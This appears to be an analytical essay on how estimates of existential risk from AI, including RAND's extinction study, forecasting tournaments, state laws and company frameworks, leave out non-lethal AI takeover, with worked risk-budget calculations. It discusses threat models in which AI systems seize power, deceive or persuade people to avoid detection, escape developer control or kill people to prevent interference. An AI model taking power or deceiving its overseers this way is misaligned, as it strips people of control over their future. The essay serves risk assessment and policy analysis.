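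Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny group in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

He doesn't show how he got the 89 per cent, but one simple assumption reproduces it. Suppose the takeovers are exactly the 37 per cent of futures in his two more lethal groups, and that the middle group loses half its people on average. The expected death toll is then

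(29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89 per cent

If he calculated it that way, he assumed that every takeover kills at least 1 per cent of people, which excludes the bloodless takeovers at issue here. If takeovers in which hardly anyone died made up 10 of the 63 points, the expected toll would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70 per cent.

His argument about resistance is strongest for a sudden, visible attack on people who can still fight, and weaker when people have already lost the means to resist or see no reason to. His middle group also includes death tolls far below half. The Second World War killed roughly 3 per cent of the world's population, so a takeover that killed the same share would fall in that group and leave nearly everyone alive.

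The philosopher Leonard Dung also expects extinction, though he gives no probability for it. He argued in 2024 that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most likely through extinction. He reasons that AI systems would seek the resources people need to live, and that killing everyone would be a simple way to prevent interference. He finds it hard to think of a plausible reason for advanced AI to keep people alive once it no longer needs their labour. AI might do so because it cares slightly about people or has made promises to human allies, so his conclusion depends on thinking these reasons unlikely.

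However, Dung doesn't limit catastrophe to extinction. He also counts survivors as permanently disempowered if their lives depend on AI systems' decisions, as chimpanzees' lives depend on people's. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) say it is especially plausible that a takeover would be an ethical catastrophe if humanity lost control over its future. His work therefore supports the objector's prediction that people would die, but not the premise that a catastrophe requires deaths.

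MacAskill is much more hopeful about survival. In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he put the chance that the human species continues past 2100 after disempowerment at more than 50 per cent, and perhaps 80 per cent or higher. He noted that current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that a few AI systems might preserve people out of nostalgia, to keep a promise or to study them. He also expects that in most cases of disempowerment, people would generally be "pretty fine with it".

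A few sympathetic AI systems could protect people only if the others let them. By contrast, Greenblatt argues that if even some systems want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the rest stop them or reach an agreement.

### The estimates side by side

The last column of the table gives what each estimate implies about how often at least half of humanity survives.

| Estimate | Condition | Event and probability | Share that leave most people alive |
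|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, reply to Soares, 2023 | AI takeover | Billions die: about 50% | About 50% or more |
| Christiano, separate guesses, 2023 | None | AI takeover: 22%. Most people die because of one: 11% | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, revised comment | Misaligned AI takeover | More than half die: 40%. More than 99% die: 20% | About 60% |
| Greenblatt, notes, 2025 | Misaligned AI seizes effectively all power | Average share who die: 50%. Extinction within 300 years: 25% | 23–75% |
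| Greenblatt, later comment on the notes | The same | Industrial growth kills more than half, or does something as bad: 35%. Something like extinction: 25% | At most 65% |
| Levin, 2026 | AI takeover | Average share who die: 89% | At most 22%, if the reconstruction above is right |
| Dung, 2024 | Permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI | Extinction: the likeliest form, no figure | Unknown |
| MacAskill, 2026 | Human disempowerment | The species continues past 2100: over 50%, perhaps 80% or more | Unknown |

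Greenblatt's and MacAskill's estimates assume different kinds of takeover. Greenblatt excludes takeovers in which AI systems gain power by trading with people and mostly keep their side of the deals, which removes many of the gentlest routes, including much of gradual disempowerment. MacAskill includes them, which may explain part of his optimism. The estimates also measure different outcomes. MacAskill's 80 per cent is for the survival of the species, which needs only a few thousand people, so it would be compatible with the deaths of nearly everyone. Greenblatt counts some living people as dead, such as those whom an AI system has rewired without their consent to approve of it.

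All these figures are judgements. Christiano said his separate guesses deserved about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. Greenblatt called his notes low-effort. The two also rely on many of the same arguments, so their estimates shouldn't be treated as independent. For deliberate takeovers, an estimate of anywhere from about 20 to 65 per cent that most people would survive is within the range of these authors' views. Gradual disempowerment needs its own figure, probably a higher one, before anyone uses these shares in a risk budget.

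Some evidence could narrow the range. Researchers could test whether AI systems with flawed goals still avoid harming people when doing so makes those goals slightly harder to achieve, and whether they keep promises once they no longer need to. Neither test would prove how a far more powerful system would behave, but repeated failures should lower the estimated chance that most people survive. It would also help to know whether AI systems are likely to gain power before machines can run the economy without human workers. A system that takes power before then has more reason to keep people working, but it is also weaker, so it has more reason to fear them. Signs of a race among several AI systems that couldn't make binding agreements would suggest more deaths, even if each system would have preferred to spare people.

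## Finding what a weapon-based estimate leaves out

If between 20 and 65 per cent of deliberate takeovers would leave most people alive, an estimate that counts only mass death could miss a large part of the risk from AI. A reader can usually find out whether it does by asking four questions:

1. What outcome counts as the catastrophe?
2. Does that outcome require a certain number of deaths?
3. Are the rows causes of catastrophe, such as AI, or means of killing, such as pathogens?
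4. Is there a row for everything else?

The reasoning behind an estimate is worth reading as well as the definition it uses. An author might define catastrophe by lost potential, as Ord does, but estimate its probability by considering only plagues and missiles. The estimate would then leave out non-lethal disempowerment, even though the definition covers it.

A table that sorts risks by means has no row for a bloodless takeover. Many tables mix causes and means, though, because AI affects so many other dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops about biosecurity, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and military AI, concludes that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". It treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and AI can raise all three by making attackers more capable, making systems harder to understand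 and leaving less time to respond. It also considers futures in which AI systems escape oversight and become the threat themselves. Its list of consequences includes long-term institutional damage as well as casualties, so a forecaster could apply the same formula to a bloodless takeover.

If a budget defines every row by deaths, an "other" row covers more causes of death but still leaves out permanent disempowerment without mass killing.

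### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2025, is a clear example of a weapon-based estimate, although it gives no probability. The project's hypothesis, as Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer, who proposed the project, and two colleagues looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI system that tried to kill everyone could succeed, not whether one would try.

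The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the findings of RAND researchers who examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberately heating the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens, but an AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer notes that even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis, since the gases could in principle make Earth uninhabitable, but it was unclear what AI would add.

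The researchers also identified four things an AI system would need in any of these scenarios, and concluded that the attempt would fail if any were missing. A non-lethal takeover needs only some of them.

| What RAND says extinction would require | Would a non-lethal takeover require it? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing human extinction | No. Any goal that more power would serve could be enough |
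| Control of key physical systems through their computers | Yes. This is a large part of what taking over means |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Probably, at least until people can no longer resist |
| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | No. People are still alive to do the maintenance |

In RAND's analysis, controlling physical systems and persuading people matter as means of killing. An AI system that did both without going on to kill people would fall outside what the study measures. The AI systems in the running example have taken over the world, but by that test they are not an extinction threat, which is correct.

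Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems gain enough physical control and persuasive power for either project. If 5 per cent of those systems wanted to cause human extinction, and half of that group could run without people, the chance of all four conditions holding is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 per cent

An extinction estimate would then leave out the other 9.75 per cent, whatever the AI systems did with their power. Some of them might do nothing bad with it, so 9.75 per cent isn't the chance of disempowerment, but a forecaster would have to look for disempowerment in that part of the risk.

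### Taking control before killing anyone

An obvious reply to RAND is that people who seize power by force seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' population of about nine million, and the Dutch surrendered because they thought further resistance was hopeless. More people had died in the earlier fighting, but the total was still tiny compared with the number who came under occupation.

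The comparison shows that an attacker can take control with far less killing than extinction requires, and can do much of its killing afterwards. It doesn't show that control is harmless. The occupiers went on to murder about 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, and it took foreign armies to end the occupation.

This order of events weakens even the study's conclusions about extinction, because RAND mostly examined how hard it would be to kill everyone while people could still fight back. The researchers reasoned that nobody could heat the planet that much by accident, because the work would have to stay hidden from human observers. But AI systems that already controlled governments would have nobody to hide from. They could make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of industrial growth, which Greenblatt expects to be the source of most of the extinction risk. Isolated communities would seriously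 hinder an attacker in a hurry, but a ruler with no opposition would have centuries to find them.

A very capable system also might not limit itself to three methods that people already know about. The study's hypothesis covers every possible scenario, so examining three of them could refute it but not confirm it.

RAND's defenders can reasonably reply to the complaint about scope that the researchers chose a narrow question and didn't hide it. Vermeer wrote that they were "interested only in a complete wipeout of our species", and that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was not enough. RAND was also aware of the wider concern, and its website carries *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper from the journal *Science* that lists an irreversible loss of human control among the risks. A small team can make progress on whether a given weapon could kill everyone,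 but it might never finish studying every way that AI could ruin the future.

The defence is weaker for the policy advice in Vermeer's article. He rejects halting AI development, arguing that it would sacrifice benefits people value to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Judging that trade requires the probability of every bad outcome a halt might prevent, but the study examined only one. He also recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would make it harder to kill everyone, but they wouldn't stop AI systems from gaining control of a government. The AI safety research he supports is better suited to the wider problem.

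### Forecasts that count bodies

The most detailed forecasts of AI catastrophe also define it by deaths. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to estimate various dangers and try to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

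In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of humans died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 were left. With 8 billion people in the world, AI systems could take permanent control and kill 799 million people without causing either outcome. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100 in a summary co-written with the institute.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
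|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these rows | 8.0% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The AI experts' medians for AI were much higher, at 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction.

The tournament gave AI its own row, which wasn't limited to known weapons, so it avoids one fault of the weapons objection. The forecasters considered several means that AI might use, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains. There was no row for all other causes, but the separate question about any cause serves a similar purpose. The superforecasters' total for extinction is about twice the sum of the rows, which suggests that they saw considerable danger outside them. That inference is shaky, because medians from separate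 questions don't have to add up, and the pathogen figures come partly from a later survey. Even if the inference is right, the additional dangers must also kill nearly everyone to count toward the total.

Some of the reasons forecasters gave for low estimates don't apply to disempowerment. One was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little incentive to make the large effort needed to kill them. That is a good reason to doubt extinction, but a system that ignored a village in the Andes because it posed no threat could still control everything that decided the village's future. Another was that AI systems might look for resources in space instead of on Earth, which fits Bales's example of people who keep their planet but lose the rest of the galaxy.

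Hadshar compares the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent with Ord's 10 per cent and notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader and his period twenty years longer. The 26-fold gap therefore can't all be disagreement about what AI will do. We can't tell from the tournament how much of the gap comes from the definition, because nobody there had to estimate the probability of the futures that only Ord's definition includes.

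### A broader definition that still misses them

In a 2023 follow-up, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million for at least a million years. This definition is an improvement because it can include outcomes in which people survive, but only if the survivors are few or poor. It would not include AI systems ruling 8 billion comfortable people in a booming economy for a million years.

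The concerned group's median estimate of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

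The typical member of the concerned group seems to have expected AI to become the main force in the world by mid-century, but to have thought it fairly unlikely that extinction or collapse would follow by 2100. Together, these answers imply many futures in which AI is in charge and plenty of people are alive. Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants wouldn't necessarily see AI's displacement of humans as bad, and it might not be permanent or against anyone's wishes. But the 20 per cent figure leaves out any of those futures that do involve permanent disempowerment.

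The two groups agreed more when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and added other bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was then 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Even this longer list leaves out the running example, because the people in that example would report that they were doing fine.

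The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, still used the 10 per cent death threshold. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2 per cent if it is slow. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. A precise death toll does not settle this disagreement, which is again about causes and means.

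### Thresholds in California and New York

American state laws set much lower thresholds. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

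The law mentions loss of control, but only as a cause of injury or financial loss. An AI system that escaped its developer and stole $2 billion would meet the law's threshold without hurting anyone. The shipping company's system would never meet it, because it breaks no law, saves its owners money and gradually becomes impossible to remove over ten years without an incident at any point.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same definition. The version the governor first signed required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments that brought the act into line with California's law in March 2026. An earlier draft of the California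 bill had also used 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. Legislators in both states therefore changed how many people had to be hurt, but kept injury and property damage as the test.

The duty to report incidents is slightly broader. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. Even if nobody is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them to get round their monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This second requirement would be the most useful part of both laws against a takeover, although "catastrophic risk" is still defined by the 50 people and the $1 billion.

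The next table applies the thresholds to four imagined events, all caused by AI.

| Event | Tournament catastrophe | Tournament extinction | 2023 existential catastrophe | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems rule permanently and people live in comfort | No | No | No | No, unless one incident along the way is harmful enough |
| A permanent takeover kills 5% of people | No | No | No | Yes |
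| A plague kills 15% of people and civilisation recovers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All but 4,000 people die, and their descendants rebuild within 10,000 years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If an existential catastrophe is defined by lost value or potential, the two takeovers could qualify, depending on what the AI systems did next, while the plague and the near-extinction probably wouldn't if people recovered fully. A death threshold can therefore leave out existential catastrophes and include events that aren't. To turn a tournament figure into an existential risk estimate, a forecaster may need to subtract the part that covers disasters people would recover from, as well as adding something for disempowerment.

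### The European code and the companies' own rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a different approach. Its chairs, on a Future of Life Institute website, describe it as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example.

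This list includes loss of control and manipulation as risks in their own right, alongside weapons, and has something like a catch-all category. A developer therefore can't dismiss these risks because nobody would die. But under the code, each developer assesses only its own models, and gradual disempowerment could come from thousands of individually acceptable models that together leave people with nothing to do. The code also gives no probabilities, so a forecaster can use it to choose which risks to include but not to estimate how likely each one is.

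OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction on persuasion. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it monitors, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It kept some capabilities that matter for control, such as undermining safeguards and replicating without help, in a separate list for further research.

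OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion was that it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria for a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Permanent disempowerment is about as severe and irreversible as a harm can be, but it is hard to measure. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion, and in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive".

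The persuasion experiments give OpenAI some support, but a framework that assesses one capability at a time could miss persuasion combined with dependence on AI. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, but only as examples of severe harm.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It still requires harm on a severe scale, and because it focuses on misuse by people, it covers only part of what a misaligned model might do through persuasion.

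### The case for counting deaths

People can agree on a death toll, or on whether humanity has gone extinct, without agreeing on what makes a future valuable. Forecasters need such agreement to learn from their mistakes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Clear questions help because forecasts can be scored against what happened, which would not be possible for a question about "humanity's potential." The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall.

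For the long-range questions, though, the advantage is smaller than it looks. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. That method doesn't use the death toll, so it would work just as well for a question about permanent loss of control, provided the participants all understood the question the same way.

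A clear threshold matters even more in a law than in a forecast. Under New York's law, a company has 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, so it has to be able to tell whether an incident has occurred. A law against permanently disempowering humanity would be hard to apply beforehand and impossible to enforce afterwards, because people would no longer control the courts. Legislators who worry about that outcome have to regulate the steps towards it, as they did when they required companies to report a deceptive model.

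But forecasters can also estimate the chance of a measurable political outcome that need not involve any deaths. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, using a published democracy index to settle the answer. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that the number would rise from two to at least four. The question concerns governments run by people, so it doesn't measure disempowerment by AI.

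A similar question about AI might be whether, by 2040, any national government will have ordered an AI system removed from a major public service and failed to carry out the order within two years. Journalists and auditors could settle the question. A "yes" would not prove that the loss was permanent or that it extended beyond one country, so a forecaster would still have to estimate both.

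## Adding non-lethal disempowerment to a risk budget

Several surveys mention disempowerment, but the main ones group it with extinction, so they don't give forecasters a separate figure for non-lethal disempowerment.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers on such risks. The 2,778 participants, about 15 per cent of those invited, had recently published at six leading AI venues and took part in late 2023. Most of them answered one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One question had no time limit, one covered the next 100 years, and one covered only cases where people can't control advanced AI.

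In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees a similar question, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of sceptical and concerned forecasters used a different definition, which covers extinction and collapse but not disempowerment.

| Who answered | Outcome | Number of people | Median | Mean |
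|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 100-year version | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, control version | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
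| Concerned forecasters (Rosenberg and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or collapse by 2100 | 11 | 20% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical forecasters | The same | 11 | 0.12% | 0.46% |

These figures don't show how much of the risk is non-lethal. Two researchers could both answer 5 per cent, with one assigning 4.9 per cent to extinction and 0.1 per cent to survival without power, and the other doing the reverse. Their estimates of non-lethal disempowerment would then differ almost fifty-fold.

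Some respondents may not have counted the running example at all. The researchers' question required disempowerment to be "similarly" severe, and a comfortable life under AI rule may not seem as severe as extinction. Comments from the summit show that people understood "disempowerment" differently. One attendee put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. A third was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse. That was a fair reading, because the question didn't mention AI, but it means the 25 per cent median can't be entered unadjusted in the AI row of a risk budget.

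Wording also affects the estimates. The median was higher for loss of control of AI causing the outcome than for AI advances causing it in any way, even though the second includes the first and so should be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked.

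The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent to a slightly altered version of the researchers' question, but the respondents had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the original question to 241 language models. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, the models named loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of answers and almost never named malicious use, the category that included AI-made pathogens. This is weak evidence about the world, since the models probably repeat what people have published, and a loss of control could kill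 everyone or nobody.

### How close the forecasters came

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues listed eleven mutually exclusive outcomes possible by 2100 and asked for the probability of each. But they classified these outcomes by deaths and well-being, not by who holds power.

If its comfortable citizens rated their lives above 8 out of 10, the running example would therefore count as the best outcome on the list, in which powerful AI is in wide use and people are thriving. The concerned group's median for that outcome was 38 per cent and the sceptics' was 13.5 per cent. If the citizens were only about as content as people are now, the example would fall in the next category down. Some of the probability assigned to seemingly good outcomes could therefore be for permanent disempowerment, and the answers don't show how much.

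One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65 to 55 per cent, partly because they now gave more weight to takeovers that don't immediately cause extinction. They tentatively put the chance of such a takeover at 10 per cent. Under a definition like Ord's, much of that 10 per cent might still count as existential catastrophe. Some of these takeovers might also become lethal later, since one reason the participant gave was that an AI system could need time to use up Earth's resources.

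The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Ryan Greenblatt objected that the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He expected the economy to boom and whoever was in power to keep some people alive, so neither extinction nor collapse would occur. The institute's researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find a satisfactory test for an "unrecoverable dystopia". Their concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

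### Sorting futures so that each counts once

Without a survey figure to borrow, a forecaster has to build one:

1. List outcomes that exclude one another, with the same end date for all of them.
2. Divide AI takeovers by how many people die and what kills them.
3. Decide whether the budget's rows are causes or means of killing.
4. Enter each outcome in one row only, and check that the total hasn't changed.

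The list should define takeover by the power AI systems hold, since a definition based on harm would leave out cases in which people live comfortably under AI control. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. He would exclude systems that people had chosen as successors and would still endorse on reflection. Without that exception, the test would also count it as takeover when people deliberately put a well-designed AI in charge.

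Gradual disempowerment needs its own entry, and the budget needs a rule for classifying futures in which humans lose power slowly at first and then a seizure of power follows. One workable rule counts a future as a takeover if AI systems deliberately seized power at any point, and as gradual disempowerment only if they never did. A human dictatorship that uses obedient AI belongs in a separate entry.

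Christiano divided up the risk like this in his 2023 guesses. He gave 22 per cent to AI takeover, another 9 per cent to most people dying for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, and 15 per cent to ruining the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. The three parts don't overlap, so they add up to his 46 per cent for humanity irreversibly messing up its future.

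Sorting by deaths requires a threshold and a deadline. "Most people" can mean more than half of those alive at the time of the takeover. The deadline matters because AI systems might take power peacefully and cause mass starvation decades later. Greenblatt's extinction estimate used a 300-year deadline.

The budget also needs a rule for mixed cases, such as a nuclear war that kills a fifth of humanity and leaves AI systems permanently in charge. Humanity would probably have recovered from the war alone, so this case belongs with the takeovers that leave most people alive.

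A risk budget can divide its rows by cause or by means, provided that every row follows the same rule. A plague released by a misaligned AI can go in the AI row or the pandemic row, but not both. Combining rows from different authors risks counting such a plague twice or leaving it out, because a published pandemic figure may or may not include plagues released by AI.

### A worked budget

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover this century. In 40 per cent of takeovers, AI systems kill most people with nuclear weapons or pathogens, which are already in the budget. In another 20 per cent, most people die in other ways. Most people survive in the remaining 40 per cent, a share within the range of the fatality estimates for deliberate takeovers, and 80 per cent of those takeovers are existential catastrophes.

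| Outcome | Calculation | Probability | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI takeover | 100% − 10% | 90% | Not counted here |
| Takeover kills most people with listed weapons | 10% × 0.4 | 4% | Yes |
| Takeover kills most people in other ways | 10% × 0.2 | 2% | Yes |
| Takeover leaves most people alive and ruins the future | 10% × 0.4 × 0.8 | 3.2% | Yes |
| Takeover leaves most people alive and much of the future's value intact | 10% × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.8% | No |

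The existential risk from takeover is 4 + 2 + 3.2 = 9.2 per cent. A weapon-based estimate includes only the 4 per cent, so it leaves out more than half of the risk.

The 80 per cent combines two judgements, that the takeover lasts and that the AI systems waste most of the future's value. Someone who put each at about 90 per cent would get roughly 80. The example also simplifies by assuming that every takeover that kills most people is existential. AI systems that killed most of humanity might still build something worthwhile, or the survivors might regain control. If only 90 per cent of the lethal takeovers were existential, the total would be 8.6 per cent.

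The next table divides the same 9.2 per cent in three ways. The last column makes the largest adjustment for the weapons objection, because it moves every lethal case out of the AI row, including deaths unrelated to nuclear weapons or pathogens.

| Row | Sorted by cause | Listed-weapon deaths moved out | All lethal cases moved out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.2% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Nuclear war and pandemics (AI's part) | 0% | 4% | 4% |
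| Other means of mass killing (AI's part) | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Total | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

Even in the last column, AI keeps 3.2 per cent, or about 1 in 31. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics was 1 in 30.

When a forecaster adds these figures to the rest of a budget, the total depends on what each row measures. The rows of Ord's table other than AI add up to about 9 per cent. If each row gives the chance that its cause brings about the *first* existential catastrophe, no future can fall under two causes, and the sum is about 18.2 per cent. If the two figures are separate estimates of independent events, some futures contain both, and the chance of at least one is

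1 − (1 − 0.092) × (1 − 0.09) = 17.4 per cent

The difference is small here but grows as the rows get larger.

Gradual disempowerment would add to the AI row. If it had a 5 per cent chance of happening, a 30 per cent chance of being permanent if it happened, and a 60 per cent chance of ruining the future if permanent, it would add another 0.9 percentage points. Those inputs are even less certain than the ones for takeover.

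### Correcting someone else's estimate

Often a reader has a published figure that covers only lethal takeovers and wants to know how much to add. Let *L* be that figure, *s* the share of all takeovers that leave most people alive, and *e* the share of those that are existential. The missing risk is

L × s ÷ (1 − s) × e

In the worked example, *L* is 6 per cent, *s* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.8, and the formula gives the missing 3.2 per cent. The missing part would be 1.2 per cent if *s* were 0.2, the low end of the range from the fatality estimates, and 8.9 per cent if *s* were 0.65, the high end, which is more than the published figure. Someone who corrects an estimate this way should therefore report a range.

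The formula works only if *L* includes all lethal takeovers. A weapon-based figure also leaves out takeovers that kill people in other ways, so their probability has to be added before using the formula. In the example, this means adding the 2 per cent to the 4 per cent.

### The same budget with a sceptic's numbers

A sceptic might give takeover a 1 per cent chance, expect only 10 per cent of takeovers to leave most people alive, and think that just 30 per cent of those would be existential. The part that remains after moving out every lethal case is then

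1% × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per cent

That is about 1 in 3,300, roughly a third of Ord's figure for nuclear war and three times his figure for natural pandemics. Though small, the risk is large enough to include in a budget that includes natural pandemics.

The first forecaster's 3.2 per cent is about 107 times as large. The two forecasters differ by a factor of 10 on the chance of takeover, a factor of 4 on the share of takeovers that leave most people alive, and a factor of about 2.7 on the share of those that are existential catastrophes. The largest disagreement in this example is therefore about whether AI systems would take power at all, although the weapons objection concerns how people would die.

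The reply to the weapons objection justifies giving AI its own row in the risk budget unless one of the three inputs is zero, but it doesn't determine how much risk to assign to that row.

### Common errors

A risk budget can count the same case twice. If the AI row includes the 4 per cent risk of a takeover that uses listed weapons, and the rows for nuclear war and pandemics include it too, the total rises from 9.2 to 13.2 per cent. A less obvious mistake is adding disempowerment to an estimate that already includes it. Adding 3.2 per cent to the researchers' 5 per cent, or to Ord's 1 in 10, would count many of the same futures again.

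**"P(doom)" figures don't all measure the same thing.** The term refers to a person's estimate of the chance that AI brings disaster. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes, some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a similar warning but still lists many people's figures together. It puts Christiano at 46 per cent, which includes disasters that he didn't attribute to AI takeover. His narrower figures are 22 and 11 per cent. The same passage describes the researchers' mean of 14.4 per cent as extinction risk, although the question also covered disempowerment.

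One forum essayist separates the meanings more carefully, estimating a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone and about an 8 per cent chance that AI is used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Quoting only one of these figures as the essayist's estimate of AI risk would be misleading.

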